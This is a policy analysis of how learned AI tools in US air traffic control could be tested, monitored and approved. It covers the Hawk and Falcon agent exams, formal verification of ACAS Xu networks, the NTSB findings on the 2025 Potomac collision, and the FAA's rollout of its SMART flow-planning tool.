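Neither agent let aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, so both would have scored perfectly on a test that only counted losses of separation. The instructors failed them because trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, but the agents often relied on a later correction or on everything going to plan. The comments on Hawk include six failures to ensure separation in this way.

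Neither agent was a learned system. Hawk follows rules that developers wrote with experts' help, and the other agent, Falcon, uses an optimization algorithm to search for efficient routes. The exams are therefore better evidence about the value of expert examiners than about machine learning. The examiners were reasonably consistent. When at least seven instructors scored the same 19 runs, their scores had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They scored machines at least as consistently as trainees.

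Richard Cannon of NATS said in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that one agent failed because the team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam. He attributed this to limited processing power rather than the agent's design. He may be right, but an agent in service would also have to keep up with live traffic.

The project's researchers are also working on agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes two problems with such agents. People cannot easily check what the agents have learned, and many agents give a stream of tiny changes to heading or speed that pilots could not follow by radio. The first problem matters more for approval. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) addresses the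 second by combining small changes into one instruction.

According to Aerospace America, Bluebird planned a shadow trial for 2026 in which an agent would receive live traffic data. Using an agent to control real aircraft is much further off. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the validation and regulatory work this would need as beyond the project's immediate scope.

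### What a formal proof can establish

A formal proof can cover every input in a range, while a test checks only some of them. The best-known example in aviation comes from ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an imminent collision and tell them how to avoid it. Its developers computed the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored the results in tables. The table for ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, took up about two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes.

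*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, describes a program for proving properties of these networks. Each network has 300 units that either pass a number on or output zero. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check exactly. There are 2^300 combinations, far too many to try. The program avoids most of them by fixing a unit's state only when the proof depends on it.

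They proved, for example, that none of the 42 networks they checked for this property will ever advise that the aircraft is clear of conflict when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. When they tried to prove a different property, about aircraft that are far apart vertically, the program found that the network gave the wrong kind of advice for an input that random testing could easily have missed.

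In their 2022 paper *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran later examined whole encounters instead of single pieces of advice. They found cases that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew in a straight line. This does not contradict the earlier proofs, which each covered a single moment, because a series of individually reasonable turns can still end in a collision.

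Proof tools have improved greatly since 2017, and an annual competition between them now uses the ACAS Xu networks as a standard test. Aviation has been more cautious, and the published standards for ACAS X use the tables. The FAA's roadmap gives ACAS X as an example of machine learning already in use, but this refers to how developers produced the system's logic, not to a neural network on board. In 2021 French researchers proposed a compromise in which the network gives advice wherever they can prove it agrees with the table, and a small piece of the original table takes over everywhere else.

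For the alert filter, developers might prove that if two alerts are identical except for the projected distance, the filter never hides the closer one while showing the other. That proof would be useful, but they could not prove that the filter never hides a real conflict. Such a proof needs a formula for what counts as real, and developers train a filter because they don't have one.

### A simple monitor around the learned part

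Because nobody can prove enough about the filter, developers can surround it with a monitor, which is ordinary software that they can trace and test in the usual way. The monitor would show every alert with a projected distance under 500 feet, every alert outside the operating domain, and every alert that the filter had not scored within a second. The approval would then depend much less on the filter, which could hide only alerts about aircraft expected to pass at least 500 feet apart.

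If 60 percent of the tower's false alerts have a projected distance under 500 feet, the monitor reduces the share of all false alerts that the filter can hide from 90 percent to at most 36 percent. The ATO can measure this effect on old recordings before it buys anything, and may find that a filter with a proper monitor is not worth the money.

The monitor also relies on the same radar and altitude data as the filter. Homendy pointed out that an airworthy altimeter's design allows some error. If a helicopter reports the wrong altitude, the monitor may calculate a distance of 550 feet when it is really 450, and leave the decision to the filter. The limit should therefore include a margin for such errors.

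When the filter fails, controllers still have the original conflict alert, but other learned systems lack such a fallback. If a tool lets an airport handle 16 percent more arrivals, controllers who take over after a failure may have more traffic than they can manage by hand. Until the operator has shown in a simulator that controllers can safely reduce traffic after a sudden failure, it should keep traffic at a level they can handle without the tool.

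### The rules in force and in draft

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which continues to change. A developer can test a learned system before use but must test every new version too, which limits how often the developer can update it. With a learning system, nobody can approve each version in advance, so assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research problem, which gives an operator another reason to prohibit learning in service.

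The FAA also suggests gaining experience first with aircraft functions whose failure would have only minor effects. The alert filter does not qualify, because hiding the wrong alert could contribute to a collision. The roadmap does not provide a method for approving it either. It is mainly about aircraft and related systems, and explicitly excludes AI that makes the use of airspace more efficient. Its principles would still be useful to the ATO, but the AOV would have to work out the details.

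In Europe, EASA proposed broader rules on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. These detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation cover assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to systems that learn from data, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The proposal is generic, but EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second one would connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

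EASA planned the second proposal for 2026 but did not include it in a list of recent publications that September. The agency had published the third version of its guidance, also as a proposal, on 3 June. European operators can therefore see what regulators are likely to ask for, but some of the details that would bind them are still missing.

Under the guidance, level 1 AI assists a person, while level 2 AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. The alert filter fits level 2 better because it automatically selects which alerts to hide, though it fits imperfectly, since the controller cannot oversee a decision that leaves no trace on the screen. A vendor would probably describe the filter as level 1 because the controller still directs the aircraft.

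Developers also need an agreed way to meet such rules. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which describes the gaps in existing standards. Its main document, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers the development and assurance of aviation systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the final version in June 2026, although EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had given the end of 2026. Until regulators accept a final version, each developer has to negotiate its own method.

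US agencies must also follow a general rule on federal use of AI, memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI that performs safety-critical functions in traffic control systems is presumed to be high-impact. An agency must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, have someone outside the project review that assessment, monitor the system, train its users and provide for human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply.

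An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office, review it every year and publish a summary of it.

The first ground for a waiver is sensible, since delaying a useful safety tool can lead to deaths. The second is too broad for an air traffic operator, because nearly everything it does is a critical operation. The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and under the memorandum, a safety overseer such as the AOV has no part in the decision. The FAA could add its own rule: "A waiver for a system that affects air traffic takes effect only once the overseer agrees."

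A vendor can also argue that its tool falls outside the definition because the tool only advises, and its output is therefore not the principal basis for anything.

### Whether a human decision-maker makes the system safe

Phillip Buckendorf, whose company builds SMART, told KUNR, "The machine never makes a decision." FAA staff and local managers are supposed to review each of the tool's suggestions before acting on it, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Such arrangements rest on the claim that a qualified person will catch the software's mistakes.

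Research on people who work with automated advice only partly supports this. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information that the software lacks, such as that a runway is about to close.

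Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

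The results from radiologists may not apply to controllers, who often act before their present alerts sound. But controllers have learned over many years that these alerts are frequently useless. A tool that is right 99 times out of 100 gives them much less practice in disagreeing with it. They may also lose practice at the task itself. A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28 percent of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

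Leaving the decision to a person is not enough to make a system safe, because the person also needs time to make it. Before the Washington collision, the conflict alert worked, and a qualified controller who was handling 12 aircraft responded about six seconds after it activated. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it, but he did not issue the standard safety alert that the NTSB thought could have averted the collision.

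Human review offers even less protection with the alert filter, because controllers never see the alerts it hides. EASA is right that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The panel that rates the risk should count human review as a protection only to the extent that someone has measured its effect. For a tool that gives recommendations, testers can plant wrong ones in a busy simulation. If controllers reject 80 percent of them, the panel may assume that review removes at most 80 percent of such mistakes.

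The filter's benefit is harder to measure, because it depends on whether controllers become more attentive. To reliably detect a fall in overlooked alerts from 5 percent to 1 percent, testers would need about 280 real alerts with the filter and another 280 without it. Normally only one in 100 of the tower's alerts is real, so each half of the experiment would take 28,000 alerts, or 28 months of traffic. A simulator can present real alerts much more often, but controllers who expect them will pay closer attention than they normally would in the tower.

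The AOV will therefore have to decide before anyone knows whether the filter prevents more missed conflicts than it causes. It could reasonably approve a fixed-term trial at three towers once the filter has passed the test on 3,000 conflicts and the monitor is in place. The trial should begin by dimming alerts instead of hiding them, so that controllers can still see the filter's mistakes.

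## Watching the system in service and acting on warnings

The ATO will learn from a trial at three towers only if somebody looks for the filter's mistakes and acts on what they find. The collision near Washington on 29 January 2025, in which no learned system was at fault, shows how both steps can fail. An Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest US air accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The controllers worked for the ATO, which had a documented safety management system (SMS) and a separate overseer, the AOV.

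### The last minutes

The jet was approaching the airport's main runway when the controller asked its crew to circle to a shorter one, runway 33. The new path took it across the river and over Helicopter Route 4, which followed the east bank. Helicopters on that stretch had to stay at or below 200 feet. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33, and closer if the helicopter flew farther out over the water.

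The two aircraft relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said that he had the jet in sight, but several airplanes were approaching in the dark and he had probably picked out the wrong lights. His crew had not heard the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. When the controller told them to pass behind the jet, somebody in the helicopter pressed the microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words. The aircraft collided at 278 feet, and the helicopter crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, which is within the tolerances for an airworthy instrument.

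The jet's collision warning system announced nearby traffic about 20 seconds before impact, but it is designed not to give climb or descend instructions when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. The tower's conflict alert came 26 seconds before impact. Homendy cited a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect an abnormal event, so the alert left little time to prevent the collision, whereas the FAA had had years to make the crossing safer.

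### What the records showed

The FAA's data contained many signs of the danger, although analysts produced some of these counts only after the accident.

| Source | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls between airplanes and helicopters |
| Radar, wider limits | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of height, about 390 a month |
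| Radar, narrower limits | Same | 85 encounters within 1,500 feet and 200 feet of height, about 2 a month |
| Automated risk reports | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 encounters around the airport that software flagged for review |
| Radar tracks on the northern part of Route 4 | January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 helicopter flights above the maximum altitude at some point |

The two counts of 85 are a coincidence. Most of the 390 monthly encounters were probably harmless, because a helicopter pilot who can see a jet most of a mile away may legally fly that close to it, but the radar counts do not show who was using visual separation. The closest 85 are more worrying. The pilots' reports were easy to overlook because they made up about half a percent of the 16,116 reports that airline pilots filed about the airport in those years.

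The automated reports are the strongest evidence of a missed warning. Software scored each encounter by the aircraft's distance and closing speed, and sent the riskiest to ATO reviewers. The reviewers classified none of the 874 reports as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The reports from the last four months came after the accident, but the rest were available before it.

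National monitoring did not single out the airport as risky either. One common measure counts how often airliners' collision avoidance systems order pilots to climb or descend. Near Reagan National the rate was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But these systems suppress such orders close to the ground, where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. The airport looked safer than average partly because the measure could not count the most dangerous encounters.

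### Why the warnings changed so little

The ATO's reviewers mostly judged whether controllers had complied with the rules, and paid less attention to how close the aircraft had come to colliding. FAA guidance sets no minimum distance for visual separation, so two aircraft could pass very close without breaking a rule. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close". A regional safety manager told the NTSB that his reviewers did not normally look up voluntary reports about the same events, and that two reviewers might judge the chance of a collision differently.

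Inspections of the tower had the same weakness. In June 2022 a visiting team found 33 items out of compliance by the second day, and stopped the inspection to help the tower correct them. A year later another team saw helicopters flying under the final approach path. In November 2024, two months before the accident, inspectors heard a controller tell arriving crews that helicopter pilots had them in sight before the pilots had said so. The managers treated these findings as faults to correct at one tower, but the investigators concluded that the ATO should have recognized wider problems with how much traffic the airport was handling.

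The FAA had software that could have partly remedied those problems by evening out the flow of arrivals. It had been in place at the regional control facility for 10 to 12 years, but the FAA had never activated it, citing its budget and other priorities. Controllers called their own approach "make it work", which included sending some arrivals to runway 33 to create gaps on the main runway. The FAA partly activated the software in October 2025.

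The information also did not reach everyone who could have used it. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had triggered a warning in an airliner's cockpit. One operator changed its procedures once it found out. The jet's airline could not see the radar counts. The Army had no programme to analyse its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often its crews exceeded the altitude limit. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident.

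In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided close to the site of the later accident, controllers at the tower formed a working group that proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of "continuity of government operations or security". The investigators found no record of the proposal or any reply.

In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office refused because the term applied to places on the ground. It did adopt the group's noise-related changes to helicopter zone boundaries. The refusal followed the charting rules, but nobody then had the job of finding another way to warn pilots.

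Route 4 also shows a weakness of concentrating oversight on changes. The FAA first published the helicopter chart in 1986 and never significantly altered the routes, so they were already part of the airspace system that the FAA accepted as a baseline in 2005. The main remaining check was an annual review of the chart, and the FAA could not produce a record of any such review.

### Fear of retaliation and the response since

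A quality control specialist who had worked at the tower contacted the NTSB after she retired. She said managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising safety problems. At the public hearing, officials moved ATO managers away from their subordinates because they feared the managers' presence was influencing testimony.

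Controllers still used the voluntary system, which received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. This is consistent with her account, because filing a protected report takes less courage than insisting that a manager record an embarrassing mistake. According to Claims Journal (2012), the inspector general found in 2012 that the FAA was collecting controllers' reports but not using them effectively to improve safety, although the controllers' union disagreed.

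The investigation ended with 50 new recommendations, including the audit of the ATO and the panel on its safety culture. The Air Current reported that the inspector general planned to begin the audit by September 2026 and officials had agreed to examine the safety culture. It is unclear whether either review has started.

AVweb's *Senate Panel Advances FAA Safety Review* (2026) reported that a Senate committee has advanced a bill for a different panel. Under the bill, the FAA Administrator would convene independent experts to review safety management across the whole agency. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary, the review would include safety culture and internal audits, and the Administrator would have 60 days after the bill becomes law to convene the experts.

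Bedford told senators in *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident* that he was committed to taking action. But he declined to promise that the FAA would carry out all 33 recommendations addressed to it, according to *Duckworth Rips FAA Administrator for Failing to Implement Urgent NTSB Safety Recommendations*, a press release from the office of Senator Duckworth, one of his critics. Some caution is reasonable, since J. Todd Inman, a member of the investigating board, warned that many older airliners lack the technology for a cockpit display of nearby traffic, one of the main recommendations. Inman still wanted the FAA to fix its organizational problems first, and did not think the missing technology excused delay on them.

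### What the investigation says about the AOV

The final report says very little about the AOV beyond describing its duties, which include monitoring the ATO's safety performance. None of the findings or recommendations names the AOV. A separate overseer did not prevent this failure, and the report does not explain why. The AOV may have lacked the data, the staff or the authority, or it may have raised concerns that the ATO ignored.

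Timing is part of the answer, because in 2023 the AOV still needed the ATO's agreement to gather information, and the directive that gave it open access came only nine months before the accident. But the FAA branch that contained the AOV had some relevant information. It also ran the programme that pools safety data from airlines, and that programme had identified some risk near two bridges on the river from airliners' cockpit warnings.

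The recommended audit covers the ATO's safety management but not the AOV's performance. The inspector general could also ask the AOV which of these records it had seen before 29 January 2025 and what it did about them. Without an answer, a government copying the arrangement can't tell whether to give its overseer more data, more people or more power.

### Drift

Traffic at Reagan National has changed enough to cause errors in a system trained on old data. Air taxis, private aircraft and military aircraft made up 43.8 percent of airplane flights under instrument rules in 2007, but only 1.3 percent in 2025. An alert filter trained on recordings from 2007 would have learned partly from kinds of flights that have since almost disappeared, even though traffic changed little from one month to the next. Other changes are sudden. Patterns that had been common for decades stopped when the FAA removed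 part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025.

Drift can also happen when the inputs look the same but the correct classification changes. Suppose helicopters near one tower usually turn away at a certain bridge, so the filter learns that alerts just before the bridge are false. Then a new operator's pilots start flying straight on. The radar tracks at the moment of the alert look the same as before, but more of the alerts are now real.

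The operator can detect a change in inputs quickly because nobody has to decide which alerts were real. If helicopters usually account for 100 of a tower's 1,000 monthly alerts, the count would reach 130 by chance only about once in 440 months if the alerts were independent. But one conflict can set off several alerts, so the operator should count conflicts instead or allow a wider margin. A jump in the count is a reason to test the filter on helicopter alerts, though it doesn't prove that the filter has become worse. Until the test is done, the filter can let every helicopter alert through.

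To find the problem at the bridge, reviewers have to look at hidden alerts and see what the aircraft did next, because checking inputs would not reveal it. At 50 towers, the hypothetical filter hides about 44,600 alerts a month. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about nine full-time reviewers. The operator could start with the hidden alerts that were followed by aircraft coming close to each other, but should also check a random sample, because aircraft sometimes stay apart only through luck.

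### Retraining and vendor updates

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the filter. The operator can check the vendor's claim that the new version is better by running it in shadow mode beside the old one for a month. The 50 towers produce 50,000 alerts a month, so if the versions disagree about 0.2 percent of them, reviewers have 100 cases to examine, which takes a little over three hours. If 40 of the 100 are helicopter conflicts that only the new version would hide, the operator has found a serious problem. This comparison will miss mistakes that both versions make, so it cannot replace the approval tests.

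The new version should then start at a few towers, and the old one should stay installed so that staff can switch back within minutes. The vendor should not be able to update the filter remotely. The operator can install urgent security fixes itself after a shorter test, to limit the delay that a vendor may object to.

Updates to other equipment can also change what the filter receives, even though the filter's version number stays the same. A new radar tracker, for example, might smooth an aircraft's path differently or report positions every second instead of every five. Any change to equipment that feeds the filter should therefore trigger the same comparison, with the old and new inputs run through a single version of the filter.

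### Records for investigators

After an accident, investigators need to rerun the filter's decision exactly. They need the model version and its threshold, the inputs, the score and what the filter did with the alert. They also need to know what the controller's screen showed, what the controller said or did, and when.

The inputs must be the ones the filter actually received. On the night of the collision, the controller said the jet was "circling", but the word was not on the helicopter's cockpit recording. Investigators with only the tower's recording would have believed the crew knew the jet was circling. Similarly, a radar track cleaned up afterwards may differ from the one that led the filter to hide an alert.

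The operator should also save the facts surrounding each warning immediately. Researchers studied 366 occasions within ten nautical miles of Reagan National when an airliner's collision-avoidance system instructed its pilots to climb or descend. They could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of them. The NTSB warned that identification becomes difficult months or years later, and asked the FAA to notify everyone involved while the data still exist.

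Storing the records costs little. If each record took 100 kilobytes, the 600,000 alerts a year from 50 towers would fill about 60 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. It is harder to make sure that old decisions can still be reproduced from the records, because software can give slightly different results on new hardware and a vendor can go out of business. The operator should keep its own copy of every software version, replay a hundred old decisions each month and check that the results match.

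Controllers may fear that managers will use these records against them, and the accounts of retaliation at the tower make that fear reasonable. If controllers change how they work because they feel watched, the records will become less useful. The operator could give the records the same protection as voluntary reports, with exceptions for deliberate violations and gross negligence.

### How long an alarm takes

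Somebody has to decide how many bad events should set off an alarm. If the filter hides 1 in 100 real alerts, it should hide about 5 a month across the 50 towers. Suppose the operator sets the alarm at 10. If the events are independent, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly *k* events when the average is *m* is e^(−*m*)*m*^*k*/*k*!. The chance of an alarm is 1 minus the sum of these chances for every *k* below the alarm level.

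With a monthly average of 5 and an alarm at 10, the chance of a false alarm in any month is about 3.2 percent, or about one every 31 months. If the true rate doubles to 10, the chance of an alarm in any month rises to 54 percent. The operator would notice the doubling after about two months on average, and within three months nine times out of ten.

With fewer events, the alarm is much slower:

| Expected events a month | Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubled rate |
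|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 31 months | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 3 | 69 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 months | 4 months |

If 0.5 events are expected in a month and the alarm goes off at 3, there is about a 13 percent chance that a doubled rate will go unnoticed for two years. Setting the alarm at 2 shortens the time to detection but causes about one false alarm a year, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously, as controllers do with nuisance alerts.

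The same expected count of 0.5 can reflect very different levels of risk. If the filter meets the stricter limit of 1 in 1,000 and reviewers check every hidden alert, it hides 0.5 real alerts a month, and a doubled rate would hide 6 more over a year. The operator would also expect a count of 0.5 if the filter hid 5 real alerts a month and reviewers checked only one hidden alert in ten. In that case, a doubling that went unnoticed for a year would hide 60 more conflicts. Because the alarm would look the same in both cases, every monthly count should come with the share of hidden alerts that reviewers checked.

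If the vendor replaces the filter with a retrained version every three months, a version that doubles the rate will usually be gone before an alarm that takes a year goes off. The operator should keep one running count across versions and label each event with the version that caused it. Adding each month's excess over the expected number of events to a cumulative total will usually reveal a lasting increase sooner than checking each month's count separately.

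These alarms only detect change. Near Reagan National, airliners and helicopters came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically about twice a month. If that rate was steady, an alarm set at double the usual number would have sounded by chance about once every seven months, and reviewers looking for an increase would have found none. The operator therefore also needs an absolute limit, based on how many such encounters are acceptable.

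### Rules for stopping

On the night of the collision, the only stopping rule was the controller's own unwritten one. He told investigators that he would have asked for a separate helicopter controller if two more helicopters had arrived. The tower's procedures gave no guidance on when a controller should ask for relief. The tower had required supervisors to log when and why they combined the two jobs, but it dropped this requirement in 2023.

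If the procedures had barred one controller from handling both jobs with ten or more aircraft on frequency, the supervisor would have had to separate the jobs about 13 minutes before the collision. Even an imperfect limit would have spared a busy controller from judging whether he was too busy. The right number is easier to choose in hindsight, though, and a limit of ten might be needlessly strict on a quiet evening at another airport.

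A stopping rule should therefore specify the signal, who must act, the deadline, and what happens if that person does nothing. For the filter at 50 towers, it could look like this:

| Signal | Who must act, and by when | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| The filter hides an alert with a projected distance under 500 feet, which its monitor should prevent | The tower supervisor switches it off as soon as anyone finds out | The ATO's safety service switches it off remotely the same day and informs the AOV |
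| 10 hidden real alerts in a month | The safety service reviews all of them within ten working days | The chief operating officer and the AOV automatically receive the unreviewed cases |
| 25 hidden real alerts in a quarter | The chief operating officer suspends the filter everywhere within 24 hours | The AOV orders the suspension and informs the Administrator |
| A month without review results | The chief operating officer restarts the reviews within five working days | The filter switches off, and the AOV is told automatically |

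The monthly alarm triggers only an investigation because it will sometimes be false. Reaching the quarterly limit in the executive's sign-off stops the filter, because that would rarely happen by chance alone. Missing results also count as a warning, since otherwise the easiest way to avoid an alarm would be to stop checking.

"Stop" must mean moving to a state known to be safer. For the filter, that state is the original conflict alert. For a tool that lets an airport handle more arrivals, the rule should set how far staff must reduce traffic before turning it off. Some equipment, such as the only radar covering an area, cannot be switched off safely, so the rule should require more space between aircraft instead.

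The people whose performance the signal measures should not be able to loosen the limit on their own. If the count reaches 9 one month, a manager may look for reasons to raise the alarm level from 10 to 15. The operator should need the AOV's consent to loosen a limit but should be free to tighten one without anyone's consent. No change should apply to a count that has already begun.

Some warnings never appear in a count. The controllers who wanted to move Route 4 could point to a location, a near collision and a remedy, but no one had to answer them. This rule would have helped: "The operator must answer a written safety proposal from its staff within 60 days, and must send any refusal, with reasons, to the overseer." Most proposals would probably be minor, and some would be wrong, so the overseer would have more to read. But the AOV would have learned of the proposal to move Route 4 more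 than ten years before the collision. It would also have learned of the hotspot that the charting office refused to print.

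## How the FAA launched its SMART flow-planning tool

On 21 September 2026, less than 20 months after the collision, the FAA began using an AI tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) to plan traffic around the same airport. By 10 November, it had extended SMART to the whole country. The FAA's own rules call for a risk assessment, a responsible manager and a monitoring plan when a change could affect safety, so the launch gives a fair idea of how much of that work outsiders can see.

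### What the tool does

SMART is a tool for traffic managers, who work hours ahead and try to stop any airport or stretch of airspace from getting more aircraft than it can handle. Controllers, by contrast, keep aircraft apart from minute to minute. In Senate testimony in May, Bedford (2026) argued that the FAA had always responded to capacity shortages as they occurred and now needed to plan for them.

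According to the FAA's June 2026 fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the tool analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to predict where traffic will build up. It then recommends routes and departure times, mostly for flights that have not left yet. It takes in about 200 data streams, including controller staffing figures, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

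Suppose SMART predicts at 1 p.m. that storms will cut an airport's arrivals from 50 to 30 an hour at 5 p.m. A traffic manager can then delay some flights at the gate and send others around the storm. If the storm never comes, those flights have been delayed unnecessarily. If it comes at 4 p.m., too many aircraft are already on their way, and controllers have to hold or divert them.

On 22 June 2026, the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, to build SMART. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the tool as an enhancement within a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will replace the old software at the FAA's national command centre. One contract covers both, and FedScoop puts its value at nearly $876 million over 12 years. KUNR reported that the company already sells a similar product, Flyways, to Alaska Airlines and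 other carriers.

The FAA's public descriptions of SMART do not distinguish between what it has learned from data and what it calculates. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it uses predictive AI and machine learning, not generative AI. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says it looks for the best path for every flight in the country. SMART probably uses different kinds of software for prediction and for choosing routes. Developers usually train a program on past data to forecast how a storm will reduce an airport's capacity. Choosing routes from those forecasts is an optimization problem, in which the software looks for the plan with the least total delay that keeps every part of the airspace within its limit. Engineers have solved such problems without machine learning for decades, and a tester can check a plan by adding up the delays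 and confirming that it breaks no limit.

SMART probably uses trained models for its forecasts and calculates its routes without them, but this is an inference. The company could instead have trained software to suggest routes directly. A list of the models and what each one outputs would settle the question.

If the inference is right, testers should concentrate on the forecasts, because optimization tends to favor options whose forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose ten routes would all take equally long, and the forecast for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the software picks the route with the shortest forecast time, that forecast will be 7.7 minutes too short on average. Plans can therefore be too optimistic even when the forecasts are right on average. Testers would miss this if they checked the forecasts only as a whole,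 without separately checking those for the routes SMART recommended.

Some members of Congress worry that SMART could "hallucinate" safety-critical information. That word usually describes generative models making things up, so it may not fit SMART, but a traffic manager may find a mistaken forecast just as convincing as a hallucination.

### From the contract to nationwide use

Bedford was personally leading the programme by April 2026, when The Air Current reported that three companies were competing for the work. FLYING reported that the tool would first focus on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. Thirteen weeks after the award, the FAA started limited operations in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, "We slow roll this," and told travellers to look for gradual improvement by the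 following summer.

More than two dozen House Democrats asked Duffy and Bedford on 9 October to pause the tool. Their letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) refers to a 90-day evaluation that was supposed to come before nationwide use. They asked for answers by 19 October. On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the GAO to audit SMART and FMDS. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, the request sets no deadline and covers risk assessments, testing, performance standards, training and the choice of Washington as the first location.

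The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, day 50 of the planned 90. The nationwide ground stop came three days later, and the FAA traced it to its telecommunications network, not to SMART. On 24 November a group of 24 House Democrats asked the FAA to provide, by 30 November, the data behind the expansion and its plans in case SMART fails. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

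When Bedford testified before the House aviation subcommittee on 1 December, Representative Hank Johnson asked him which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. According to MeriTalk, Bedford answered that a safety officer was embedded in the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmarks. He said SMART was expanding because people in the industry wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region.

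That reason has some merit, because the FAA cannot learn from autumn traffic around Washington how well SMART predicts snow in Denver or thunderstorms in Florida. But if the purpose was to collect more evidence, the FAA was still running a trial, and it could have limited the number of flights and set an end date. The 90-day evaluation also ends on 20 December, so it misses the summer thunderstorms that cause some of the worst congestion. Even if the evaluation were completed successfully, the tool would remain largely untested in the season when the FAA needs it most.

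### The FAA's assurances

The FAA's strongest argument is that SMART runs separately from the equipment in towers and en route centres. If the software crashes, controllers still have their radar displays and radios. They also keep full authority over the distance between aircraft. This makes SMART much less dangerous than the hypothetical alert filter, which could hide a warning seconds before a collision.

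Separate computers do not keep a bad suggestion from affecting controllers, though. If traffic managers accept one, controllers have to handle extra aircraft. The FAA expects SMART to reduce controllers' workload, but if its forecasts can do that, they can also increase it when they are wrong, so a risk assessment has to count both effects.

SMART's separation from older systems may also weaken over time. The FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* allows five years to replace the current flow management system. If SMART fails today, traffic managers can go back to the tools they had in August. Once FMDS has replaced those tools, the FAA will need another fallback.

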